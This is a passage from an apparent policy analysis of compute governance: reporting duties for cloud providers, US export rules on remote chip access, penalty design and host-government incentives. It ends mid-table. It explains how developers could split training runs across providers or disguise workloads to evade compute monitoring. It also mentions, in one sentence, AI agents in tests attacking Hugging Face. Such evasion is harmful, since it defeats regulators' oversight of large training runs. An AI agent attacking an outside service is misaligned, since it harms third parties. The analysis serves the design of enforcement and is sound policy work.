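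Banking history suggests that a reporting duty needs some enforcement, though perhaps not very large fines. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for large cash transactions between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Then the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000, and reporting rose sharply across the industry. The fine was small for a bank, but still more than the cost of filing a report. Customers responded by working harder to avoid being reported.

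### Splitting a run among providers

When a bank had to report cash transactions above $10,000, customers who wanted to avoid a report usually made several smaller ones on different days or at different banks. The United States eventually made this a crime in itself, known as structuring.

An AI developer can do much the same. Suppose its training run needs 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 104 million chip-hours, and each provider must report any customer that uses more than 10^26 FLOP. The developer rents 29,000 chips from one provider for 75 days, saves a copy of the half-trained model, and finishes training it at a second provider. Each provider bills about 52 million chip-hours, or 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so neither has to report the developer.

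Shared reporting would catch this. Each provider could report customers' usage above a much lower threshold, say 10^25 FLOP, to a central body, which would add up each customer's total across providers.

| How the developer rents | FLOP at each provider | Reported separately above 10^26? | Revealed by shared reports above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Two providers, half each | 7.5 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
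| Sixteen providers, equal shares | 9.4 × 10^24 | No | No |

The developer could still escape by using sixteen providers, but it would be hard to find that many with enough suitable chips, and harder to move the work among them unnoticed. Heim and colleagues make a similar argument about separate reporting. Each new generation of models has tended to need about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold were just above today's models, the developer of the next generation would need more than ten providers to stay below it. This argument holds for a run of 10^27 FLOP but not for one of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

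Providers could monitor the rate of use as well as the total. In the example, 29,000 chips working together for 75 days looks like half of a reportable run, even though the total stays below the reporting threshold. If the developer instead trained at both sites at once, the two sites would have to exchange a lot of data, which providers could notice because they measure traffic in and out of their data centres.

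Shared reporting works only if the central body can recognise the same customer at different companies, which depends on the identity checks. American antitrust law may also restrict competitors from exchanging information about their customers, so Egan and Heim asked the government for guidance on what providers may share. Sending reports only to a public agency might avoid part of this problem. A developer could also place half its training run with a foreign provider outside the scheme, which would not report at all.

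### Verifying what the customer claims

The provider can ask a customer what it plans to run and then compare the answer with what the machines do. Large-scale training is recognisable because it keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with heavy traffic among them and little contact with the internet. Serving a finished model to the public looks different, because requests arrive from outside and the load varies.

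Software can learn to tell such patterns apart, at least in the laboratory. Heim and colleagues describe classifiers, trained on measurements from more than 3,000 jobs at MIT, that were 95% accurate at distinguishing AI jobs built on ten different model designs. They warn that researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves on a small range of hardware, and that a 5% error rate may be too high in practice. For example, if a provider hosted 1,000 large jobs a year and ten were reportable, a classifier with that accuracy would find nine or ten of them but also wrongly flag about 50 others.

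A customer can also disguise its work, for instance by using chips inefficiently or sending pointless traffic. Heim and colleagues think the wasted computing power may make many disguises too expensive. But in the invented case, if the disguise doubled the chip-hours, it would add $300 million to the developer's bill, and the developer would still keep $200 million of its gain from skipping the assessment.

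Even perfect classification would leave out most of what a safety regulator wants to know. Billing data can't show a job's purpose, because a model for designing medicines could use the same chips for the same number of hours as one for designing poisons. It also can't show how a model behaves. A bill for OpenAI's tests in July would have looked much the same whether its agents were solving harmless exercises or attacking Hugging Face. The provider in the invented case would also send the same bill whether or not the developer had assessed its risks. Billing data alone therefore can't meet Kraakman's condition on detection.

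Some of this could change with confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip keeps a customer's code and data secret even from the provider. The same hardware can let a customer prove one fact about a job without revealing the rest, such as that it ran a particular safety test and got a particular result. In 2024 nobody had fully tested these methods in commercial use. Someone would also still have to decide whether the test was the right one.

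For now, a certificate is the more realistic check. In Heim and colleagues' version, the provider would give the developer access to the chips only after the developer proved it had notified the government.

### Cutting off the service

A provider can easily close a customer's whole account, but stopping one particular model is much harder. Heim and colleagues judge that a provider can't yet do this without looking at the customer's code or data, because it can't otherwise tell which model is running. If a developer trains one model and serves another to hospitals, closing its account could therefore interrupt both.

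The provider could also take milder steps, such as refusing extra chips, slowing a job down, or suspending the machines working on it until the regulator has looked at the case. Suspending a training run needn't destroy it, since the developer can usually restart from a saved copy. An interruption still costs money, so customers need some way to appeal.

Under an official order, the provider doesn't have to decide whether the customer has broken a rule, which is the hardest part of its task. It only has to obey, and a regulator can easily check that it did. If providers instead had to cut off customers on their own suspicion, and faced a large fine for missing a violation but none for a false alarm, they would have good reason to drop any customer that looked troublesome.

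### Privacy and constitutional objections

The more a law requires providers to find out, the more likely it is to conflict with their customers' privacy. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data and keep the keys, and offer confidential computing, which prevents even the providers' own engineers from seeing the data. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) considers how American courts might treat laws that undermine these protections.

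Customers could object under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't bind a private company that searches files for its own reasons, but a company that searches because the law compels it may count as the government's agent. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), for example, an appeals court held that Google had not acted for the government when it scanned customers' files for images of child abuse, because federal law required it to report any it found but not to look for them. Lu expects courts to accept a duty to report known training runs on similar grounds, and to be much more suspicious of a duty to search customers' data.

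Basic usage figures probably have little privacy protection. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that callers have no right to keep the numbers they dial from the police, because they give those numbers to the phone company, which records them for its own business. Chip-hours and payment details are similar. Customers have a stronger privacy claim over encrypted data because they have deliberately locked the provider out, but the courts haven't settled the point and some scholars think encryption makes no legal difference.

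Providers can also object to reporting rules under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech, including reports. Courts generally allow compelled business disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. A requirement to report chip-hours should easily meet that standard. A rule that makes providers judge whether a customer's model could help criminals would require an opinion, and Lu thinks it would face a stricter test.

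Lu also argues that forcing a provider to build a way round its own encryption would be compelled speech, because code can express ideas and this code would contradict the company's promises. This is the least certain part of Lu's argument. Courts treat code that only performs a function differently from code that expresses something. In the best-known dispute, the FBI obtained an order in 2016 for Apple to help unlock a gunman's iPhone, but got into the phone another way before the courts had fully resolved the matter.

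Supporters of provider duties can meet most of these objections by asking for less information. Their schemes concern a few large companies, while European data protection law mainly protects individuals. The figures that a provider already collects for billing reveal no trade secrets except the scale of the work, which rivals would still like to know. But narrower duties are less useful, because the figures a government can most safely demand reveal almost nothing about whether a model is dangerous.

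Foreign customers may worry less about American constitutional law than about the US government using a safety scheme to spy on them. Heim and colleagues point out that it used surveillance powers to demand access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022. If these customers move to providers elsewhere, the scheme will no longer cover them. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could instead report to the customer's own government, at least among allies.

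### Developers that own their data centres

Everything so far assumes that the provider and the developer are separate companies. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so no outside provider bills them for that compute. A law can treat such a company as its own compute provider, as Heim and colleagues recommend, and require it to keep the same records. But the company would then be reporting on itself, which adds little to the reports it must already make as a developer.

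If developers had to report their own training runs, a fine for a missing report would fall on the company that decides about the risk assessment. But violations would be harder to detect, because a developer that breaks a training rule has a strong reason to hide its run, while an independent provider has little reason to hide a customer's.

Regulators would need other ways to find out. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower protections, direct inspections, and a register of who buys advanced chips. The register would show that a company owned 29,000 of these chips, enough to complete a 10^26 run in 100 days, but an inspector or an employee would have to establish that the company had actually done the run.

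The American government briefly required owners of very large clusters of linked chips to report them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the reporting threshold at a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second. This was high enough to exclude some clusters that could train models above the order's separate threshold of 10^26 total operations. For example, 29,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second each reach only 2.9 × 10^19, less than a third of the reporting threshold, but they can train such a model in a little over three months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

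A developer might also split a run by doing half its training on its own chips and renting the rest, so shared reporting would have to include in-house computing. Investment ties also make providers less independent of developers. Amazon, for example, is Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners may be tempted to file false reports together, since both profit if the model arrives sooner. They propose extra outside scrutiny of these pairs, and perhaps using antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships.

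### Two attempts to legislate

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have turned much of Egan and Heim's scheme into law, but only for foreign customers. Accounts owned entirely by Americans would have been exempt once the provider had verified their ownership. For all other accounts, whatever the customer's size, American cloud companies would have had to check identities and beneficial owners, keep the records for at least two years after the account closed, and make their foreign resellers do the same. Critics complained that this would harm privacy and the competitiveness of American providers while doing little to stop hackers.

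A provider also had to report within 15 days when it knew that a deal with a foreign customer could lead to the training of a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report had to give the estimated number of operations, the start and finish dates, and the customer's security practices, but it did not have to mention a risk assessment. The rule covered investments as well as rentals, so a provider that gave a foreign developer computing credits in exchange for shares would have had to report a large training run that used those credits.

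Lu reads the proposal as requiring providers to report what they know, with no duty to monitor. That seems to slightly understate the proposed duties, because the U.S. Department of Commerce also wanted each provider to describe its procedures for identifying such deals and the tools it used to detect training runs. A provider with neither would have been in an awkward position. A customer who challenged the rule as a compelled search would probably have cited this requirement first.

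The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was higher. In the invented case, the contract is worth $300 million, so the maximum would be $600 million. At a 25% chance of being caught, a provider that hid the run would expect to lose $150 million, three times its $50 million margin. Wilful violations could also bring a $1 million fine and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. But the provider could avoid these penalties and keep its margin by filing the report, and it would have no reason to ask whether the developer had assessed the risks.

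The power to cut customers off was also weak. The department could bar foreign people or whole countries from American cloud services, but only over malicious cyber activity. Providers would have had at least 180 days to comply, which is enough time to finish a 100-day training run.

The rule was still a proposal in March 2025. By then Trump had revoked the order that was the basis for requiring reports on training runs, but the identity checks were based on a separate order he had issued in January 2021.

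California's SB 1047 would have covered domestic customers too. It applied to operators of computing clusters with the same peak capacity of 10^20 operations a second. When a customer rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would have had to keep these records for seven years and show them to the attorney general on request. It would also have had to be able to shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models, a requirement closer to an emergency brake than the federal proposal.

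An operator faced a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one. Penalties for related violations were capped at $10 million, a fifth of the provider's margin in the invented case. Such penalties might have made operators keep records, as the Bank of Boston's fine made banks do, but they would hardly have persuaded an operator to give up a valuable customer. A data centre with the 29,000 chips in the earlier example would also have fallen below the bill's threshold for clusters, although it could have trained a model large enough to be covered.

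Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, criticising its focus on the largest and most expensive models. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept a version of the duties on developers but dropped those on compute providers.

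## Penalties on compute providers and chip suppliers

California dropped its duties on compute providers, but American export law can already penalise a company for supplying computing power to the wrong customer. The law regulates who gets the computing power, regardless of whether their models are safe. If country A in the invented case were China, the developer's training run could require an export licence even after a flawless risk assessment, while if it were France, the developer could skip the assessment without breaking any export rule. Export control is useful here mainly because it shows how suppliers react to the threat of a penalty.

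### Renting chips they could not buy

Since 17 November 2023, the American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China have also covered businesses elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, confirms that a seller needs a licence to supply these businesses.

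A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore couldn't buy the chips, but no rule clearly stopped it from renting them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Smugglers probably took some of those chips on to China, but a Chinese company that could legally rent chips in Malaysia had much less need for smuggled ones.

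The Wall Street Journal documented one such arrangement in November 2025. Aivres, a Californian server maker, sold 32 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat installed the roughly 2,300 chips in a Jakarta data centre for use by INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that works on AI for finance and medicine. INF Tech could not have bought the chips without a licence, but on the usual reading of the rules at the time, nobody in the chain needed a licence to let INF Tech use them.

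### The November 2026 rule

The bureau tried to close this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect immediately on 19 November and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), relying on reporting by TechCrunch, said that Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned days earlier amid a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) described the rule as the first policy response to that scandal.

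**Who needs a licence.** Exporters of advanced chips, or of servers containing them, need a licence if they know that the hardware is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The same requirement applies to anyone who re-exports the hardware from one foreign country to another or transfers it within a foreign country. The bureau decides applications case by case, so this is not a complete ban.

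The data centre can be in any foreign country and can belong to an American company. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or supplies models for a restricted company. If a Singaporean start-up rents chips in Malaysia to train a model for a firm in Beijing, those chips count.

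Commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop, are exempt. A data centre may provide any amount of computing power for them, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement and the systems only rank, filter or suggest things to users. Billing records don't show what a job is for, so the provider will often have to take the customer's word that a system meets this condition.

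The licence requirement applies to access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the bureau's measure of chip computing power. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,978 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,824, so it takes 759 H100s to exceed the threshold. The Jakarta data centre would be at about three times the threshold even if its newer chips were no faster than the H100.

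This is a small number of chips for frontier AI. At the speed assumed earlier, 758 of them would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the bureau never enforced and has now formally withdrawn, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. The new threshold will therefore affect many customers who are nowhere near training a frontier model.

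The count covers a single data centre or a group of "linked" ones, meaning sites that share work and resources as a single system. This makes it harder to split a large training run across sites to stay below the threshold. But a Chinese company could still rent 700 chips at each of five unlinked sites, 3,500 in total, without any site reaching the threshold. It could use them for separate jobs, such as answering users' questions with a finished model.

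An exporter breaks the rule only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use at the time of the transaction. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026), so an exporter can't protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts.

The exporter must ask the foreign data centre who its customers are and who owns them, and should keep records of the answers. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre's failure to answer is a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. WilmerHale goes further, saying the exporter is then presumed to know of a violation.

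Suppose a chip supplier asks a data centre in country H whether any of its large customers have a Chinese parent, and the data centre replies that its contracts forbid it to say. If the supplier ships the chips anyway, and a Chinese company turns out to be using 2,000 of them, the government can presume from the unanswered question that the supplier knew. It doesn't need to find an email in which a salesman discussed the Chinese customer. In Becker's terms, this raises the chance of a penalty without any improvement in detection, because it makes each case easier to win.

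Honest data centres may also struggle to answer the questions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may need to know about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to that information. A refusal to answer is therefore weaker evidence of guilt in the rule's first months than it will be once companies have rewritten their contracts.

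Duties on chips continue after the sale. If a data centre starts providing computing power above the threshold to a restricted company, the bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the owner, operator or other party making the transfer needs a licence. This applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers must warn buyers about this duty when they ship chips without a licence.

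A data centre that was already serving restricted companies above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by that date is apparently not enough. WilmerHale notes that the bureau did not identify which prohibition the licence would lift, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear which arrangements qualify for the 90-day period.

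The rule also requires licences for chips sent to five countries, whatever the chips are used for, which puts pressure on the places that host data centres as well as on the firms that supply them.

### What a violation costs

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the penalties. The maximum civil penalty per violation is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Inflation adjustments had raised the $300,000 figure to about $374,000 by 2025. Wilful violations carry criminal penalties of up to a $1 million fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison, the same maximums as in the 2024 proposal on customer checks. The government can also ban a company from dealing in American exports.

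For large deals, the maximum penalty depends on what counts as the transaction. If it is the computing contract in the invented case, the maximum is twice the contract price, or $600 million. But the Act regulates the movement of goods, so the relevant value might be that of the chips. At $30,000 each, 29,000 chips cost $870 million, and the maximum would be $1.74 billion.

A penalty based on the size of the deal is a weaker deterrent for sellers with high margins. The provider's margin is a sixth of the price, so a penalty of twice the price would wipe out its expected profit if the chance of paying exceeded about 8%. Nvidia keeps roughly three-quarters of its revenue after production costs, so the chance would have to exceed about 37%.

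Actual penalties can also be far below the maximum. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion of drives to the Chinese company Huawei without licences. This was the largest civil penalty the US Bureau of Industry and Security had ever imposed on its own, but it was 27% of the value of the sales, and the law allowed up to 200%. A penalty at that rate cancels the profit only if the seller's margin is below 27% and the government catches every sale.

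The ban on American exports is a much greater threat. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, agreed in 2017 to pay nearly $1.2 billion for illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that the company had lied about disciplining the employees involved, and cut it off from American parts. ZTE stopped its main operations within about a month. It then paid another $1 billion, replaced its board and accepted American-appointed compliance monitors to get the ban lifted.

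A data centre operator in Jakarta might similarly ignore an American fine, since it may have no US assets to seize. But its business depends on buying the next generation of chips. The threat of "future export restrictions" therefore gives the bureau influence over operators it can't easily take to court, at least until they can buy good enough chips elsewhere.

### Doubts about the legal basis

The bureau may not have the power to impose every part of the rule. In *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), an unrelated rule, it acknowledged that the 2018 Act authorises it to regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of "items". Renting out a chip doesn't move it, and WilmerHale quotes earlier bureau advice that providing computational capacity falls outside the export regulations because the provider sends the user no goods, software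 or technology.

The bureau argues that a change of use is itself a transfer. The export regulations lend this some support, because they have long defined an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use. The argument is fairly natural if a data centre permanently reassigns a thousand chips from a Malaysian bank to a Chinese developer. It is more strained if the same chips work for the bank in the morning and the developer in the afternoon, since the operator would be making a new transfer every day without touching the machines.

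The legal doubts about the rule are weakest for new shipments. A supplier that sends chips abroad is plainly exporting an item, and the Act allows the bureau to restrict exports based on their intended use. Chip suppliers are therefore less likely to win a court challenge to the rule than foreign operators whose chips were already installed.

Congress could remove much of the uncertainty by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly extend export controls to the use of chips through the cloud. The House passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it had not become law when the bureau issued its rule. If it is not law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. In the meantime, the bill weakens the bureau's position here, as it did in the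 Fable dispute, especially because the bureau had urged Congress to pass it.

The bureau's most aggressive claim is that the 2023 restriction on exports "for" a Chinese company already covered a data centre if such a company was the exclusive or primary remote user of its computing power, meaning that it used more than half. The bureau wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call its claims about earlier deals significant but contestable. Penalising a company for something the regulator had appeared to allow would raise a question of fair notice. It would also do little for deterrence, since a penalty now cannot change a company's decision to sign a contract in 2024.

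Companies may struggle to get a ruling on any of this. The 2018 Act exempts export controls from most of the procedures American courts normally use to review regulations. A company could argue that the bureau had exceeded its powers altogether, perhaps as a defence against a penalty, but it would have to risk the penalty first. Most will probably comply with a rule their lawyers doubt, because they can't do without the chips during a dispute.

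### Nvidia's limit

Nvidia has its own rule against selling to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. This resembles the bureau's reading of the 2023 restriction, which depends on whether a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. The new threshold works differently because it is a fixed amount rather than a share.

| Data centre | Rented to Chinese firms | Over Nvidia's 50% limit? | Over 12 million TPP? |
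|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 600 chips (9.5 million TPP) | Yes | No |
| 10,000 H100s | 4,000 chips (63 million TPP) | No | Yes |

Nvidia's limit excludes the smaller data centre, although the new rule wouldn't require a licence for it. The limit allows the larger one, which has more than five times the computing power that triggers the rule. Nvidia therefore can't rely on its own policy to stay within the law. A buyer can also get below 50% without renting fewer chips to Chinese firms, by buying more chips for other customers, which Nvidia has no commercial reason to discourage.

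The policy still shows that a supplier will voluntarily turn away some sales. Kraakman's conditions for gatekeeper liability include a lack of adequate private incentives, and here the supplier has at least some, though the threat of legal trouble is presumably one of them. The policy also shows that suppliers prefer simple limits they can apply to every buyer. Such limits are easy to administer, but they apply equally to a Chinese hospital and a military laboratory.

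### When a penalty makes a provider refuse too many customers

A supplier seldom knows for certain that a customer will break a rule. It has a suspicion, and has to decide whether the business is worth the risk. If it can only accept or refuse, and considers only money, it refuses when

suspicion × chance of penalty × penalty > margin

Suspicion is the probability that the customer is a violator, and the chance of penalty is the probability that the authorities penalise the provider if the customer is one. The developer in the invented case faces a 25% chance of a penalty. Suppose the provider faces a 40% chance, because it is easier to find and its billing records are evidence. The provider's margin is $50 million.

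A penalty of $125 million then costs the provider an average of $50 million for each violator it serves. This equals its margin, so the provider turns away only customers it is sure are violators. A penalty of $2.5 billion costs it an average of $1 billion per violator, so it refuses anyone who seems more than 5% likely to be one, even though 19 out of 20 customers at that level of suspicion have done nothing wrong.

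Suppose the provider has 100 large customers. Of these, 5 look 80% likely to be violators, 10 look 20% likely, 20 look 10% likely, and 65 look 1% likely. If those estimates are accurate, the penalties have the following effects.

| Penalty | Provider refuses above | Customers refused | Violators among them | Lawful customers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $125 million | 100% suspicion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
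| $250 million | 50% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| $1 billion | 12.5% | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| $2.5 billion | 5% | 35 | 8 | 27 |

Raising the penalty from $250 million to $2.5 billion leads the provider to cut off four more violators and 26 more lawful customers. Some customers in both groups would then find another provider. But if other providers faced the same penalty and had the same suspicions, the lawful customers might find nobody willing to serve them.

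The $2.5 billion penalty comes from the standard deterrence formula, which divides the harm by the probability that the provider pays for it. If serving a violator causes $1 billion of harm and the provider pays 40% of the time, the penalty is $1 billion ÷ 0.4 = $2.5 billion. That would be correct if the provider bore all the losses from refusing a customer, but it loses only its margin, while the customer loses its project and the public loses whatever the project would have produced.

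Suppose those other losses come to $450 million for each refusal, so that the total cost is $500 million. Refusing a customer is then worthwhile for society only if the chance of $1 billion in harm exceeds 50%. The penalty that makes the provider draw the line there is

(harm ÷ chance of penalty) × (provider's margin ÷ total cost of refusal)

or $2.5 billion × ($50 million ÷ $500 million) = $250 million. The provider's penalty should be a tenth of the standard figure because the provider bears a tenth of the cost of its own refusals. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the direction of the correction is clear. A regulator that sets a provider's penalty as if it were fining the violator will set it too high.

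On these numbers, the maximum civil penalty under American export law is also high enough to make the provider refuse too many customers. If the provider expected a penalty of twice its $300 million contract, it would refuse customers it thought more than about 21% likely to be violators. If it expected twice the value of the chips, it would refuse those above about 7%. Whether the thirty customers with a 10% or 20% chance of being violators get their computing power could therefore depend on how the law values a transaction.

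Instead of simply serving or refusing a customer, a provider can usually investigate first. Spending $1 million on a check makes sense when refusing the customer would mean giving up a $50 million margin. If the check reliably separates violators from everyone else, a large penalty makes the provider check more carefully, and hardly any lawful customers are turned away. Over-refusal is worst where checks are expensive compared with the margin or can't settle the question. A provider can often trace a customer's owners for less than $1 million, but it is much harder to establish whether a developer did an adequate risk assessment. Large penalties on providers therefore suit ownership rules better than safety rules.

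### What happened when governments fined banks

Banks have faced penalties of this kind for much longer than compute providers have. In December 2012 HSBC agreed to pay American authorities $1.9 billion, largely for failing to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money through its accounts. Two years later BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for breaking American sanctions. Both penalties were thousands of times larger than the $500,000 penalty that persuaded American banks in the 1980s to start filing reports on cash transactions.

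Many banks responded by dropping whole classes of customer. In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money-transfer businesses that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, the largest company sending money from emigrants to their families in Somalia, where few people had any other way to receive it. Dahabshiil won an injunction that temporarily kept its account open, but Barclays did not have to show that the company had laundered money.

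The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed banks near the Mexican border for a 2018 report. It estimated that 80% of them had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 because of money-laundering risk. Some of those customers were presumably laundering money, but the report also found that 80% of the banks had limited or refused accounts for types of customer that attract close regulatory oversight. This suggests that many banks were judging customers by category instead of individually.

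Banks also cut ties with other banks. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that the number of active correspondent banks, which handle foreign payments for other banks, fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments grew.

The closures can't all be attributed to fines. Banks also faced tighter capital rules after the 2008 financial crisis, and some of the business they gave up had never earned much. The US Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main factor in decisions to drop customers. This is consistent with the refusal formula, which includes the margin. If a money-transfer business earns a bank $10,000 a year and a proper investigation costs $15,000, even a slight risk of a large fine is enough to make the bank close the account.

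Large fines can also make the information a government receives less useful. The economist Előd Takáts called this "crying wolf". A bank that fears a heavy penalty for missing a criminal, but faces none for a false alarm, will report almost everyone. Investigators then struggle to find the important reports among the rest. A compute provider that had to report suspicious training runs would have the same incentive, but there are so few large runs that an agency could probably read every report.

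The fines also did not reliably produce good checks. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Between 2018 and 2024 it had left some 92% of the value of its American transactions outside its automatic monitoring, in part to keep costs down. Its managers knew what had happened to HSBC but seem to have thought it was unlikely to happen to them. This supports the view that a regulator gains more by making detection more likely than by raising the maximum fine again.

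Compute providers have fewer customers and larger margins than banks, so they should find it easier to check each customer. The November rule may still push them to behave as the banks do. WilmerHale reads the 12 million TPP limit as applying to all the restricted companies at a data centre combined, so small customers count towards it. A provider that already rents 750 H100s to Chinese-owned companies would cross the limit by renting ten more to a Chinese-owned hospital software firm. At $4.30 an hour each, those ten chips would bring in about $377,000 a year, and perhaps $63,000 in profit. Few providers would apply for a licence or risk their supply of new chips for that amount, and the easiest response would be to tell the firm that they have no spare capacity.

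## Why penalties on host governments often miss the developer

A compute provider that fears a fine can raise the developer's price or refuse its business. A host government rarely has a contract with the developer, so a penalty on the government affects the developer only through a series of political decisions. Another state has to impose the penalty, and the host's leaders have to feel its effects, decide to enforce the rule, and have the means to do so. Even then, the developer will comply only if that is cheaper than paying the host's fine or moving the work to another country.

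If each of these five steps were 70% likely and independent of the others, all five would happen about 17% of the time. The steps aren't really independent, because a government that badly wants to stop a training run will also find the inspectors to do it, so the chance of all five would be higher. But if one step almost never happens, all five will almost never happen together, however likely the others are.

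### Country H's decision

Suppose country A threatens country H with a $1 billion penalty, perhaps a tariff on H's exports, if the developer trains its model there without a risk assessment. H thinks there is a 25% chance that A will impose it, so its expected loss is $250 million. H could send in inspectors and order the developer to stop until it has done the assessment. This would work only 40% of the time, because the developer might hide the run or finish it first. Either way, the developer would take its future business elsewhere, and H would lose a year's hosting income of $200 million.

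H gains from enforcing the rule only if

chance of the penalty × chance that enforcement works × size of the penalty > lost hosting income

The left side is 0.25 × 0.4 × $1 billion = $100 million. H would give up $200 million to save $100 million, so it leaves the developer alone. The table shows how H's decision changes under other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Average saving from enforcing | Cost of enforcing | Does H enforce? |
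|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $200 million | No |
| Penalty of $3 billion | $300 million | $200 million | Yes |
| 60% chance of the penalty | $240 million | $200 million | Yes |
| Enforcement works 90% of the time | $225 million | $200 million | Yes |
| H loses five years of hosting | $100 million | $1 billion | No |

The last row may be the most realistic, because a data centre lasts for years and a country that drives away one large customer may struggle to attract another. In that case, the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion.

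H can also respond more cheaply, by threatening the developer with a fine too small to change its behaviour. Suppose H's law caps the fine at $20 million. At a 25% chance of being fined, the developer expects to lose at most $5 million, but it gains $500 million by skipping the assessment. It has no reason to comply or to leave, so H keeps its hosting income. If H does impose the fine, it can tell country A that it has acted.

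Even H's maximum fine passes on only 2% of A's penalty to the developer. If A raises its penalty to $3 billion, H may work harder to look strict, but its law still caps the fine at $20 million. To change the developer's decision, H would have to rewrite that law or be willing to stop the run.

### Whether anyone imposes the penalty

Governments are often reluctant to punish one another, even under rules they wrote together. Countries that use the euro agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. In July 2016 the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action to meet that limit. Each could have been fined up to 0.2% of GDP, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Excessive deficit procedure* (2016). For Spain, that would have been about €2 billion. Under the Council's decision on Portugal, published on EUR-Lex,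 the fine would normally be the full 0.2%, but it could be reduced or cancelled.

The Commission proposed no fine for either country, and the Council agreed in August. No country had ever paid one, as auf dem Brinke pointed out that July in *The excessive deficit procedure has never led to a fine* (2016). Britain had voted to leave the EU in June. The economic affairs commissioner, Pierre Moscovici, said that even symbolic sanctions "would not have been understood by the public", according to the German broadcaster DW.

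The fines failed partly because they were too large to use. In 2024 the EU replaced them with instalments of up to 0.05% of GDP every six months, hoping governments would find smaller penalties more credible. A $1 billion tariff could also be too large for Country A to use, particularly if H is an ally or sells it oil.

Country A must also find out about the breach, and a host government that profits from the data centre may help to hide what happens inside it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe how states could check one another's compliance even when one is determined to hide a violation. Inspectors would need to confirm that known data centres were doing the work their owners had declared, and that the state had no hidden ones.

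Six proposed methods could back each other up, from security features on the chips to interviews with staff. But the technical methods could probably be evaded unless much more research is done on them. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and spying need less preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. If H cooperates with the developer, the 25% in the example could be far too high.

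### Who pays and who decides

The EU is better placed than most to penalise governments because its members have accepted the authority of a common court and it can deduct fines from money it owes them. Even so, fines had mixed results in three recent cases.

| Dispute | Penalty | Cost to the country | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
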